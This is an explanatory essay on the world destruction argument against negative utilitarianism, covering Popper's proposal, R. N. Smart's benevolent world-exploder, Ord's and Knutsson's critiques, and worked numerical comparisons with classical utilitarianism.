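# The World Destruction Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism and the Benevolent World-Exploder

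## What negative utilitarianism says

Negative utilitarianism is the view in ethics that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Its best-known difficulty is the world destruction argument. If the only aim is to have less suffering, then anyone able to kill everybody painlessly would have a duty to do it, since the dead do not suffer, and a theory with that consequence must be false. The objection comes from a two-page paper, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which also gave the view its name and called the imagined killer the "benevolent world-exploder". The idea under attack was Karl Popper's, though Popper meant something more modest by it. (Some reference pages, *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* among them, wrongly credit him with the name as well.)

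### Popper's proposal

Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) against totalitarian thinking from Plato onwards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was prompted to begin it by the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and the war that followed. His remarks on suffering are in the endnotes, one of which lists what he considered the most important principles of a humanitarian ethics. The first is tolerance towards all who are not themselves intolerant. The second replaces the utilitarian slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The third is the fight against tyranny, which meant safeguarding the other principles through legislation rather than relying on the benevolence of whoever holds power.

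He offered this as one principle of public policy among others, and he favoured it partly because he thought a government bent on maximising happiness would tend towards a benevolent dictatorship. NPTEL's *Economic and utilitarian theories*, a set of Indian university course notes, attributes to him a passage in which the state fights avoidable misery and leaves the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative.

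Popper's moral reason, given in a later note, was that he saw "no symmetry" between suffering and happiness. A person in pain appeals directly for help, he argued, but there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He rejected treating pain as negative pleasure on a single scale, and he denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially when one person has the pleasure and another the pain. He also wanted unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, to be shared as equally as possible. Negative utilitarianism proper doesn't require this, because only total suffering matters in it. Popper admitted that rational argument could not completely settle the question.

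So Popper was almost certainly not a negative utilitarian. R. N. Smart conceded that the example "does not quite work as it stands" against someone with two further principles, though he thought that a person who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would let that duty override them. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), his brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian, since Popper would have to have been "singularly muddle headed" to hold the view. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper himself answered that the conclusion would presumably follow if "minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but that he had only ever meant it as a rule of thumb for policy.

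### The criteria

A criterion of right action is a rule that sorts an agent's available acts into right and wrong in any situation. For each available act, let H be the total happiness in its outcome and S the total suffering, counting everyone affected, now and later.

- **Classical utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no alternative has a greater H − S.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no alternative has a smaller S.

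Classical utilitarians give equal weight to happiness and suffering. In *The Methods of Ethics*, for example, Henry Sidgwick balanced each pain against an equal amount of pleasure. The strong negative criterion leaves out happiness (H), which matters only where it reduces suffering. Without a qualifier, "negative utilitarianism" normally means this strong version.

There is a good deal of room between the two. The Swedish philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), distinguished sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism. Their main division is between strong views, which give all the weight to suffering, and weak views, which give happiness some weight and suffering more. Weak views differ in how they give suffering its extra weight:

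- **With an exchange rate:** the right act maximises H − kS, where k is some number greater than one. At k = 2, it takes two units of happiness to make up for one of suffering.
- **Lexical:** the right act minimises S, and H only breaks ties. The word comes from the way a dictionary orders its entries, where the second letter counts only if the first is the same.
- **Lexical threshold:** some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Below that threshold, happiness and suffering can be traded.

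An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose an agent must choose one of four futures, and nobody exists in the last.

| Future | Happiness (H) | Suffering (S) | H − S | H − 2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian picks A. A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of two picks B. So does someone who believes in a threshold, if only A contains torture beyond it and lesser suffering trades one for one. On the lexical version, C is right. On the strong version, C and D are equally right because nobody suffers in either. If C is unavailable, both the strong and lexical versions require choosing the empty future, which is a simple case of the world destruction argument. The weak version also requires this if its exchange rate k is above six, because even B is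 then worse than nothing.

### The trouble with each version

Ord, an Oxford philosopher who criticizes all these views, uses a sequence of cases to explain why the later versions were developed. In the first, a utopia without suffering is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes for pleasure. A strong negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. A lexical negative utilitarian does, because happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. But the lexical view also requires reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

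A threshold avoids the problem of the thorn, so Ord's argument against thresholds is more elaborate. Ord considers a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain is only finitely many times worse than its neighbour, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so if more happiness can always add more value, a large enough amount outweighs agony, and there is no threshold. To keep a threshold, a defender must accept that a barely noticeable increase in pain can make things infinitely worse, that one additional pinprick can do so, or that there is a limit to the value happiness can add.

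The essayist Brian Tomasik has proposed that suffering passes the threshold when the person undergoing it would not, at that moment, agree to continue for the sake of anything later. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because refusing every possible bargain is a real difference in the sufferer's state of mind. However, two nearly identical pains can still fall on opposite sides of it. Ord grants that the options left to a believer in thresholds are less bad than what the strong and lexical versions imply, and that he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

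Exchange rates raise a problem of units. To say that suffering counts double, one needs a scale on which a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness are the same size to begin with. If moral importance sets the scale, the two units matter equally by definition and the view collapses into classical utilitarianism. If the scale is what each contributes to a person's own well-being, the extra weight will sometimes condemn bargains that are good for everyone in them. Ord imagines a population who all want to accept five units of suffering for ten of happiness. Anyone whose exchange rate is above two to one has to call this wrong, although it harms nobody on balance. This seems to me^

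The world destruction argument is strongest against people who think happiness is good for us in its own right, which some defenders of negative utilitarianism deny.

### Why people hold such views

Most defenders start, as Popper did, from urgency. They argue that someone in agony needs help in a way that a contented person who could be happier does not. David Pearce, an independent philosopher and probably the best-known living advocate, makes the point more forcefully with an extreme case, holding that no amount of fun enjoyed by some can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues from a milder case, in which many people would refuse to make one person suffer to give another a slightly greater pleasure.

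In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor proposes a more radical view of pleasure, on which a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone who doesn't crave any change to it. A good meal is then valuable because it ends or prevents hunger, boredom or some other dissatisfaction, and someone with no cravings is no worse off without it. If Gloor is right, negative utilitarians ignore nothing valuable in itself when they leave out happiness, and Ord's utopians are no worse off with muzak as long as they don't mind it. Ord thinks this is a crazy view of what is good for a person, and it is hard to take the disagreement further.

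Ord also offers rival explanations of the intuitions. Popper compared a sufferer with someone already doing well, so his example may show only that helping the worse off takes priority. Ord tests this by comparing sparing a very fortunate person a minor pain with giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers giving the happiness, or even hesitates, was responding at least partly to who was badly off in Popper's example. Fabian Fricke, in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (2002), examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory as a basis for benevolence, though he thought two versions built on preferences deserved further study.

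Negative utilitarianism is one of a family of views, called suffering-focused ethics, that give priority to reducing suffering. Some of these views are not utilitarian. For example, a person can hold that relieving suffering is an especially weighty duty and still think that people have rights this duty cannot override.

Negative utilitarianism has little support, and Ord wrote in 2013 that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported it. But some academics have seriously held views of this kind. Arrhenius and Bykvist counted themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family", and Erich Kadlec defended the view against R. N. Smart in 2008. In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" that he hoped almost everyone could share. It holds that we should minimise conscious suffering whenever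 possible, while allowing for complications such as individual rights.

### Better outcomes, right acts and the end of a species

Negative utilitarians make both an evaluative claim, about which outcomes are better, and a deontic claim, about which acts are right, permitted or required. They rank outcomes by suffering, and they add the consequentialist principle that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Someone can accept the ranking and reject the principle. They might believe that an empty world would be better than ours, but that nobody may kill to bring it about.

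Going extinct, the process by which a species ends, is also different from being extinct, the state afterwards. The process can be a massacre or a last generation choosing to have no children, but the state is the same in both cases. A classical utilitarian can regret that state for the happiness it lacks. A strong negative utilitarian can object to the pain and terror in the process, but finds nothing bad in the state. Smart gave his ruler a weapon that kills "instantly and painlessly" to remove the suffering from the process, and with it the obvious negative utilitarian objection.

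Smart's argument has a form common in moral philosophy: if the theory is true, a certain act is right in a certain case; the act is plainly wrong; so the theory is false. Critics of classical utilitarianism argue the same way when they imagine a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five with his organs. Smart called his own case "admittedly fanciful", though less so than it would once have seemed. The case need not be likely, because a criterion meant to cover every possible choice has to give acceptable answers even in fanciful cases, whereas Popper's rule of thumb for governments does not.

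The argument is valid, so a defender of negative utilitarianism has to reject a premise. They can deny that the theory requires destroying the world, or accept that it does and deny that doing so would be wrong. They can also doubt how much our reactions to such strange cases count as evidence, or point out that rival theories have equally bad implications, in which case the argument cannot count against negative utilitarianism alone.

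## The case that the argument refutes negative utilitarianism

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart imagines a ruler who can wipe out humanity with a painless weapon. Smart argues that it is "empirically certain" that, whatever day the ruler chose, the people then alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Using the weapon is therefore bound to reduce suffering, so it is the ruler's duty if negative utilitarianism is true, even though we would surely call it wicked.

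Smart didn't assume that life is mostly miserable, and he counted only people already alive, so his argument doesn't depend on how we value future generations. It requires only that there be some suffering to prevent, even a single toothache. He explained that the act would be wicked because many of the lives destroyed would likely contain enjoyment, which a classical utilitarian can count but a strong negative utilitarian can't. In a footnote he considered another explanation, that conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it may be wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but he found the metaphysics of that feeling odd and didn't pursue it.

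Smart then turned to ordinary killing. If a painless death spares someone all later suffering, it benefits the victim, and the case against murder must rest on its effects on other people. Smart considered the family's grief, the loss of a breadwinner, and the misery of a society with no rule against murder. Grief out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, since the victim is better off, and a state licensing scheme could deal with the other effects. The killing wouldn't have to be painless, because the toothache and illness in store for most people outweigh a brief pain at the end. Smart concluded that the theory "will be unconvincing wherever we are concerned with the cutting-off of life". Ord makes the same point about the reader's mother. A negative utilitarian must think her death roughly as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live out her days in bliss. Ord doubts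 that the family's grief could outweigh so large a benefit, especially since she would otherwise grieve for others and die later anyway.

Smart held that the duty to minimise suffering would override Popper's other principles, tolerance and the resistance to tyranny. He also maintained that both principles rest on something more basic. Tyranny, for example, is bad in his view because even a benevolent one leads to misery in the long run, and this reason does not apply if the world ends. Neither answer should persuade someone who thinks that tolerance matters in its own right and sometimes matters more than suffering. The argument works against people whose only basic principle is to minimise suffering, but it leaves the position of pluralists such as Popper largely unaffected.

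Smart wasn't the first to make the argument. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The World Destruction Argument*, traces it to *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"), a Swedish book of 1955 by the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against himself. Hedenius held a form of consequentialism on which goods cannot counterbalance some evils. Arrhenius and Bykvist quote him on a child slowly dying in pain, which he could not see all the beauty in the world outweighing. (They still credit the argument to Smart.)

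### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An act is right if and only if no available alternative leaves less suffering.
2. An agent could be in a position to kill everyone painlessly, with no suffering afterwards.
3. Every other act open to that agent would leave some suffering.
4. So, from 1 to 3, killing everyone would be the only right act in that position.
5. But killing everyone in that position would be wrong.
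6. So premise 1, which is strong negative utilitarianism, is false.

Premise 3 is stronger than a critic needs, because most people would find it bad enough if the theory merely permitted the killing. If the agent could instead abolish suffering and leave everyone alive, the theory would still permit the killing, though not require it, since either act would end all suffering.

The replies differ in where they break the chain.

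| Reply | What its defender denies |
|---|---|
| Happiness has some weight, or only the worst suffering outranks it | Premise 1, in favour of a weak or threshold version |
| Rights or duties forbid the killing | Premise 1, in favour of a view that isn't purely utilitarian |
| Minimising suffering is different from eliminating it | The step to 4 |
| The attempt would cause suffering, or sentient life would evolve again | Premise 2, for any realistic case |
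| Death frustrates the wish to live, and frustration counts as suffering | Premise 2 |
| An empty world would be better, and it would be right to bring it about | Premise 5 |
| Intuitions about such cases are poor evidence | Our grounds for premise 5 |
| Classical utilitarianism would have us kill everyone and replace them with happier beings | No premise, only that the argument favours classical utilitarianism |

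The British philosopher H. B. Acton gave the reply about minimising in 1963. He granted that sudden, painless destruction would be an effective way to eliminate suffering, but he took the aim to be reducing suffering, not eliminating it. According to *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei 2026), J. J. C. Smart retorted that this is like saying zero is not a number. The retort is correct when applied to premise 1, since an outcome with no suffering has less of it than any outcome with some. To avoid it, Acton would need to include people's survival in the aim. Popper may have meant this by "for all", but anyone who adds it cares about something besides suffering.

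The reply about the wish to live is harder to answer. Suppose we measure welfare by whether people get what they want. Most people want to go on living, so killing them frustrates many strong preferences, even if they die painlessly. Arrhenius and Bykvist doubt that a preference can be frustrated when nobody is left to have it, but they think the reply fails even if it can. They imagine that everyone now alive will have a very long and satisfying life with many small disappointments. Over enough years, the disappointments add up to more than the frustrated wish to live, and the strong version again requires killing people whose futures are excellent. Everyone in this example already exists, so it doesn't depend on any disputed view about the value of creating new people.

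### A worked example

Suppose the ruler's choice affects ten billion future lives, each with 80 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Letting people live yields 800 billion units of happiness and 50 billion of suffering, and destroying the world yields none of either. A weak negative utilitarian multiplies suffering by a weight w (the exchange rate k in the earlier formula).

| View | Letting people live, in billions | Destroy the world? |
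|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 800 − 50 = 750 | No |
| Strong | −50 | Yes |
| Lexical | −50, and happiness only breaks ties | Yes |
| Weak | 800 − 50w | Only if w is above 16 |
| Lexical threshold | 750 if no suffering crosses the threshold | Only if some does |

The threshold weight of 16 is the 80 units of happiness in each life divided by the 5 units of suffering. The number of people cancels out, so a weak negative utilitarian would give the same answer for a village as for a planet. Few people would set the weight that high, since it means refusing to accept one unit of suffering in exchange for fifteen units of happiness. But the answer also depends on how good the lives are. If each life had 10 units of happiness instead of 80, anyone with a weight above 2 would have to favour destruction, and with 4 units even a classical utilitarian would. A weak negative utilitarian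 can therefore avoid Smart's conclusion only if they are fairly optimistic about how good life is, and the higher their weight, the more optimistic they have to be.

For someone who believes in a threshold, whether the ruler should use the weapon depends on what kind of suffering makes up the average of 5. If it consists of colds, sprained ankles and dull afternoons, and these trade one for one against happiness, the ruler should leave everyone alone. If one person in the ten billion suffers agony beyond the threshold, no amount of happiness in the other lives can outweigh it, and the ruler should use the weapon. In a population of that size somebody will suffer terribly, unless the world changes a great deal. So in realistic cases a believer in thresholds will usually agree with the strong version, although the threshold view seems much more moderate. If mild pains in different people can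 add up to cross the threshold, even the colds might be reason enough to use the weapon.

### One pinprick left in paradise

A case that Knutsson calls Paradise with Suffering removes nearly all the suffering from the example. Ten billion people have 80 units of happiness each, and the only bad thing that will ever happen is that one of them pricks a finger, losing a thousandth of a unit. A weak negative utilitarian would have to weight suffering more than 800 trillion times as heavily as happiness to prefer destruction, and a believer in thresholds has no reason to prefer it. But strong and lexical negative utilitarians must still destroy this world if that is the only way to prevent the pinprick. This case is harder for the strong version than Smart's, because defenders who accept Smart's conclusion usually do so by thinking of torture and cancer wards, and this world has neither.

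In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), Pearce regards the pinprick argument as a more serious challenge to negative utilitarianism than Smart's case. A defender could say that a pinprick is painful but isn't really suffering, because it brings no emotional distress. Pearce finds this ad hoc because it requires a point at which pain turns into suffering, and he asks whether the fate of the world should rest on a cut-off that is arbitrary or at best conventional. A defender could also object that philosophers trivialise the subject by talking about pinpricks while, by Pearce's figures, some 800,000 people a year kill themselves in despair. Pearce grants that this may be fair but doesn't think it makes the theory coherent, because a criterion of right action has to cover pinpricks too. He finds versions of the theory that give happiness some weight more plausible but "intellectually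 messy".

The remaining option is to accept that even a pinprick is too much. Pearce admits that almost everyone would take this as a refutation of the strict theory, and that it makes its defenders look frivolous about suffering, the one thing they claim to take seriously. He offers two replies. The first is that people in unbearable pain sometimes decide that nothing is worth it, while most of us who think life is worth any amount of suffering wouldn't be willing to test that opinion on ourselves. This is a reasonable point about agony, but it doesn't support the claim about a pinprick. Also, a person who wants to end their own life because of their own pain hasn't necessarily judged that everyone else's should end too.

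He also argues that a pinprick could commit classical utilitarians to destroying a world. Suppose that all the pleasures and pains in a world exactly balance. One more pinprick makes the total negative, so a classical utilitarian with the power to end that world ought to do so. The arithmetic is parallel, since in both cases the theory ranks the empty world above the other by only a pinprick. But the balanced world contains enormous suffering, which most people would recognise as a reason to think its end no great loss. In the near-paradise everyone has a wonderful life, and the strong negative utilitarian still sees no loss in ending it. People find this indifference more incredible than the fact that so small a pain decides the matter.

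### What the later critics objected to

J. J. C. Smart took up his brother's argument in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with the philosopher Bernard Williams. To rule out one reply, he first argued that "suffering" must mean misery that involves actual pain, or the theory becomes unclear. People found universities partly for the happiness of understanding the world, and one could just as well call this removing the unhappiness of ignorance. This redescription wouldn't block the argument anyway, because killing everyone would also end the unhappiness of ignorance. Smart then observed that a negative utilitarian should approve of a tyrannical but benevolent world-exploder, who would prevent infinite future misery.

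He doubted that many people would find the theory appealing given such "very curious consequences", though he allowed that somebody might like the principle enough to accept them. He was happy to keep the relief of misery as a rule of thumb, since we can usually do most for people by removing their miseries, and since people agree more easily about what is bad. His example was that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but both would prefer a visit to the dentist to chronic toothache. In 1989 he added that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought sentient beings were more miserable than happy. Knutsson quotes this remark and disputes it.

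Arrhenius and Bykvist, by contrast, were looking for a negative utilitarianism they could accept, because they thought that classical utilitarians give suffering too little weight. Their example is a uranium mine that gives a few people cancer but makes electricity slightly cheaper or more plentiful for a great many comfortable people. A classical utilitarian must approve of the mine if there are enough customers. They treated the world destruction argument, which they call the elimination argument, as a reason to give up the strong version of negative utilitarianism and look for a better one.

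Ord gives a more violent version of Smart's argument, writing that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life. Smart also allowed for somewhat painful methods, but his ruler's weapon was painless. If the weapon is painless, the conclusion follows from negative utilitarianism as long as destroying the world would prevent some suffering, even one toothache. A violent method also requires an estimate of how much suffering the violence would cause and prevent. Ord adds that most of us want humanity to continue because there is some positive value in it, and that a hardline negative utilitarian can't give that reason.

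Ord also writes that this was pretty much the end of the academic debate, but Acton and John Watkins had replied in print by 1963, and others have done so since. Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord for making strong claims in his essay without caveats or references to the publications that challenge them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* calls some of his claims about the theory and Popper misleading.

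### Killing and lost happiness

Critics often conflate the world destruction argument with a milder complaint, that negative utilitarians undervalue happiness. Knutsson separates the two. The milder complaint is that the theory implies we should peacefully give up any amount of happiness to avoid some trivial suffering. Most of Ord's cases are of this kind. His utopians end up with muzak and potatoes, but they are all still alive. The world destruction argument is about killing, and Knutsson thinks its phrasing has for decades helped to portray the negative utilitarian as "a dangerous fanatic".

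Removing the killing from the example tests how much of the horror comes from it. In one version, the near-paradise doesn't exist yet, and the ruler only decides whether to let it come about, pinprick included. In another, everyone alive freely decides to have no children. The philosopher David Heyd, whom Knutsson lists among those who endorse the argument, wrote about humanity ending because people collectively kill themselves or stop having children. A strong negative utilitarian still prefers the empty world in these cases, and many people will still think that a mistake. But I doubt many would call the ruler who declines to create a paradise *wicked*, which was Smart's word for the one who uses the weapon.

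This is awkward for critics who are classical utilitarians. If they say that destroying the world is wrong because of the lost happiness, the milder complaint already covers it, and the killing only makes the example more vivid. They can't say that the killing is wrong in itself, because they too object to killing only for its effects. People who believe in a right to life can say that the ruler wrongs everyone he kills, however much happiness or suffering results, but their objection applies to every kind of utilitarianism.

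### How much weight the intuition can bear

The argument so far depends on premise 5, that using the weapon would be wrong, and the evidence for it is that nearly everyone thinks so. J. J. C. Smart was uneasy about this sort of evidence. Later in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he discussed a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. He reluctantly accepted that a utilitarian must approve, and hoped that such a case would never arise. He had once been inclined to say "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He argued that our feelings about particular cases may be left over from childhood conditioning, and that it isn't obvious why they should count for more than our feelings about general principles. But he admitted that approval of utilitarianism might be conditioning too, and that in some moods he felt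 the opposite.

A negative utilitarian can say all of this about the world-exploder. Smart was at least consistent, since he never claimed that the case refuted the theory, only that it would put people off. A machine-written abstract of his 1989 *Negative Utilitarianism* attributes to him the view that moral principles express higher-order attitudes, and that unsatisfactory implications don't falsify them the way observations falsify a scientific hypothesis. On that view, the argument can make readers notice that they care about happiness as well as suffering, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about suffering.

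Most moral philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, but they disagree about how far-fetched a case may be. Arrhenius and Bykvist give little weight to cases that would require different laws of nature or a different human nature, such as Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose quality of life is millions of times higher than anyone's. But they hold that a principle should give acceptable answers in cases that are only technically impossible, since these may become possible. They think a painless end to humanity is a case of this second kind. The near-paradise provokes a stronger reaction but is probably weaker evidence, because people who go through life with only one pinprick among them all may not be human in any sense we can imagine.

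The large numbers in these cases are another reason for doubt. Ord distrusts intuitions that weigh the suffering of millions against the happiness of billions, because we picture both quantities in much the same way. He makes this point against Pearce's appeal to Auschwitz, but it applies equally to the ten billion people whose lives depend on the ruler. Knutsson, in an appendix he cut from the published paper, replies that the cases can be restated with fewer people and ordinary levels of well-being. The strong version gives the same answer about killing a hundred islanders, which seems hardly more acceptable.

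Some utilitarians discount intuitions against killing because of their origin. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks our reluctance to let a doctor kill one patient to save five comes partly from an evolved aversion to killing at close quarters by physical force, which he considers morally irrelevant. This explanation applies less well to the world-exploder, whose weapon works at a distance. Pearce argues more broadly that natural selection has biased our moral intuitions towards whatever spreads our genes. A species shaped this way would be horrified by its own extinction whether or not extinction was bad. But it would presumably also dread pain for similar reasons, and a negative utilitarian has to keep the conviction that pain is bad.

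People may also be judging the ruler rather than the act. Smart noticed that we would fear the sheriff if he could bring himself to do such a thing, even if he was right on this occasion, because of what else he might do. Readers may also not believe that the ruler is certain he can kill painlessly and is right about it, since they have never known such a ruler but know of many who killed for the good of mankind. Tabatabaei thinks the argument keeps its force partly because people do slide from reducing suffering to eliminating those who suffer. If so, that is a reason to be careful about teaching negative utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that the theory is false, since people can misuse a true theory.

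Smart's remarks on ordinary killing avoid most of these doubts. Suppose a contented hermit with no friends or dependants has thirty good years ahead of him, with a few toothaches, and somebody could kill him painlessly without anyone ever finding out. The example involves no large numbers and no paradise, and the species survives. A strong negative utilitarian must still either say that killing him would be right if it left less suffering than any alternative, or explain what is wrong with it by something other than suffering.

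## The reply that classical utilitarianism faces the same objection

The hermit case is awkward for classical utilitarians too. Suppose his killer could also create a slightly happier hermit who would not otherwise have lived. The sum of happiness minus suffering would rise and nobody would grieve, so classical utilitarianism would count the killing as right. It would also count killing everyone at once as right if the killer could replace them all with slightly happier people.

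In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends negative utilitarianism by pointing to this parallel. He observes that people who use Smart's argument are often consequentialists themselves, usually of the classical kind, and take it as a reason to prefer their own theory. Ord is an example. In a reply to Ord's essay, Knutsson calls it "peculiar" that someone "very sympathetic towards" utilitarianism should endorse the argument when others have made similar arguments against utilitarianism, and asks how Ord would answer them.

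### The replacement argument and the five cases

Knutsson traces the replacement argument to Dale Jamieson's 1984 paper *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*. Jamieson described the argument as meant to show that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. He reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this argument, so it must be older than his paper. Knutsson complains that academics have barely mentioned it since, while still citing the world destruction argument.

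Jamieson's replacements are only as happy as the people they replace, so classical utilitarianism permits the killing but doesn't require it. If the replacements were even slightly happier in total, it would require the killing. Knutsson uses this stronger form in two of his five cases.

| Case | Theory it counts against | What the agent can do | Where Knutsson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Negative | Kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, painlessly | Hedenius, R. N. Smart |
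| Paradise with Suffering | Negative | Kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Pearce |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Classical | Kill everyone painlessly when the future would otherwise hold more suffering than happiness | J. J. C. Smart |
| Suboptimal Earth | Classical | Kill everyone and create other beings, such as sentient machines, with a greater sum of well-being | Jamieson, Pearce |
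| Suboptimal Paradise | Classical | Do the same in a paradise that contains no suffering at all | Pearce |

The last case is the classical counterpart of the pinprick in paradise. Nothing is wrong with the world, but classical utilitarianism requires the agent to kill everyone in it for a gain that may be tiny.

Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument gives no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of classical utilitarianism, because similar arguments against the classical theory are at least as persuasive. Critics who prefer the classical theory therefore need a different argument, or a detailed explanation of why the similar arguments are weaker against it. Knutsson doesn't claim that the arguments fail against either theory.

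### An example with two options, then three

Suppose a ruler can either start a process that painlessly kills everyone and creates the same number of new people, or do nothing. Each person now alive has 80 units of happiness and 5 of suffering to come. Each replacement would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness per person | Suffering per person | Happiness minus suffering |
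|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the ruler has only the first two options, classical utilitarianism requires the killing, since 90 is more than 75. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because the killing would double the suffering. In this case, the people alive would be much safer under a negative utilitarian ruler.

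They would lose this protection as soon as the ruler could kill them without replacing them. A negative utilitarian prefers that third option to the other two, while a classical utilitarian ranks it last. So the example shows that classical utilitarianism can require killing everyone where negative utilitarianism forbids it, but it doesn't show that negative utilitarianism reliably protects anyone.

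With these numbers, some weak negative utilitarians would spare everyone whichever options the ruler had. If suffering counts k times as much as happiness, leaving people alive is worth 80 − 5k each and replacing them is worth 100 − 10k. The ruler should replace everyone if k is below 4, kill everyone without replacing them if k is above 16, and do nothing if k is in between. That middle range owes more to the numbers chosen than to the weak view itself. If the replacements had 100 units of happiness and the same 5 of suffering as the people they replace, sparing the present population would not be the best option at any value of k. The ruler would have to replace them if k were below 20 and simply kill them if it were above.

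### Which killings are worse

A classical utilitarian might say that at least her theory calls for killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that each theory calls for it in some situations where the other doesn't, as the two-option example shows. He also finds "fewer" unclear without an explanation of how to count possible situations.

That is a fair reply about possible situations in general, but it is less convincing once we fix the options. Suppose the ruler can always choose among all three, and that wherever there are people, there is some suffering. A strong negative utilitarian then always kills everyone, while a classical utilitarian does so only if the replacements would be better off or the future would be worse than nothing. We can compare the two views without counting situations, because the negative utilitarian kills in every situation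 in which the classical utilitarian does. Classical utilitarianism's advantage shrinks if the ruler is good at designing happy beings, since humans are unlikely to be the happiest beings possible.

Knutsson also argues that the end of the present world would be no great loss, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that human lives are "actually quite awful" and that biases make us rate them too highly. Wild animals often have many offspring, most of which die young. Knutsson also gives estimates of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Both put caged laying hens near the bottom, at −8 and −7, and both rate cows raised for meat above zero, at 6 and 2. But Norwood gives chickens raised for meat a 3,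 and Shields gives them −8. Knutsson acknowledges that these are judgment calls, and he thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. The scores are weak evidence, since the two experts differ by eleven points on one of the most numerous farm animals.

Even if Knutsson is right about how bad things are, that doesn't favour negative utilitarianism. If suffering outweighs happiness on Earth and always will, a classical utilitarian must also prefer an empty planet to this one, which is the third of the five cases. The two theories would then agree about the actual world and disagree about happier ones, where the negative utilitarian's answer is harder to accept.

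Knutsson's most promising comparison is between the reasons the two views give for killing. People often accept killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. A negative utilitarian who ends the world can call the killing regrettable but the lesser evil. The classical utilitarian in the two-option example can't say this in the same sense, since the killing leads to more suffering. She has to say that failing to create additional happiness would have been a greater evil, and Knutsson doesn't think additional happiness justifies such a serious act.

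Many people will share that reaction, but his examples make the negative utilitarian's killing look better than it is. The injured animal is better off dead, and the gunman is about to kill someone, whereas Smart's ruler kills people who threaten nobody and would gladly put up with their toothaches. A closer comparison is between killing one innocent person to spare others from agony and killing one to make room for somebody happier. The first does seem less bad, but largely because agony is so severe, and strong negative utilitarians must also kill to prevent a pinprick. When the harm prevented is as slight as the happiness gained, it is much less clear which killing is worse.

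### The claim that there is no positive well-being

Knutsson has a more radical reason for thinking that the end of the world would be less of a loss than people suppose. He believes that positive well-being doesn't exist and never will. In his view, some experiences, such as torture, are bad for the person who has them, but none are better than neutral. When he calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means that he has less discomfort than usual. His major accomplishments brought him mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what he would do next, and he wouldn't call any of it positive. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and he doesn't insist that they are introspecting badly. He thinks the disagreement is about how to classify experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone can say about it.

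If he is right, the negative utilitarian destroys nothing of value to anyone by ending a paradise. But the two theories would then have the same implications. If happiness is always zero, happiness minus suffering is just minus the suffering, so maximising it means minimising suffering. The classical utilitarian in the example would refuse to replace anyone, since −10 is worse than −5, and would prefer to kill everyone and replace nobody. So the claim can't show that classical utilitarianism has worse implications than negative utilitarianism.

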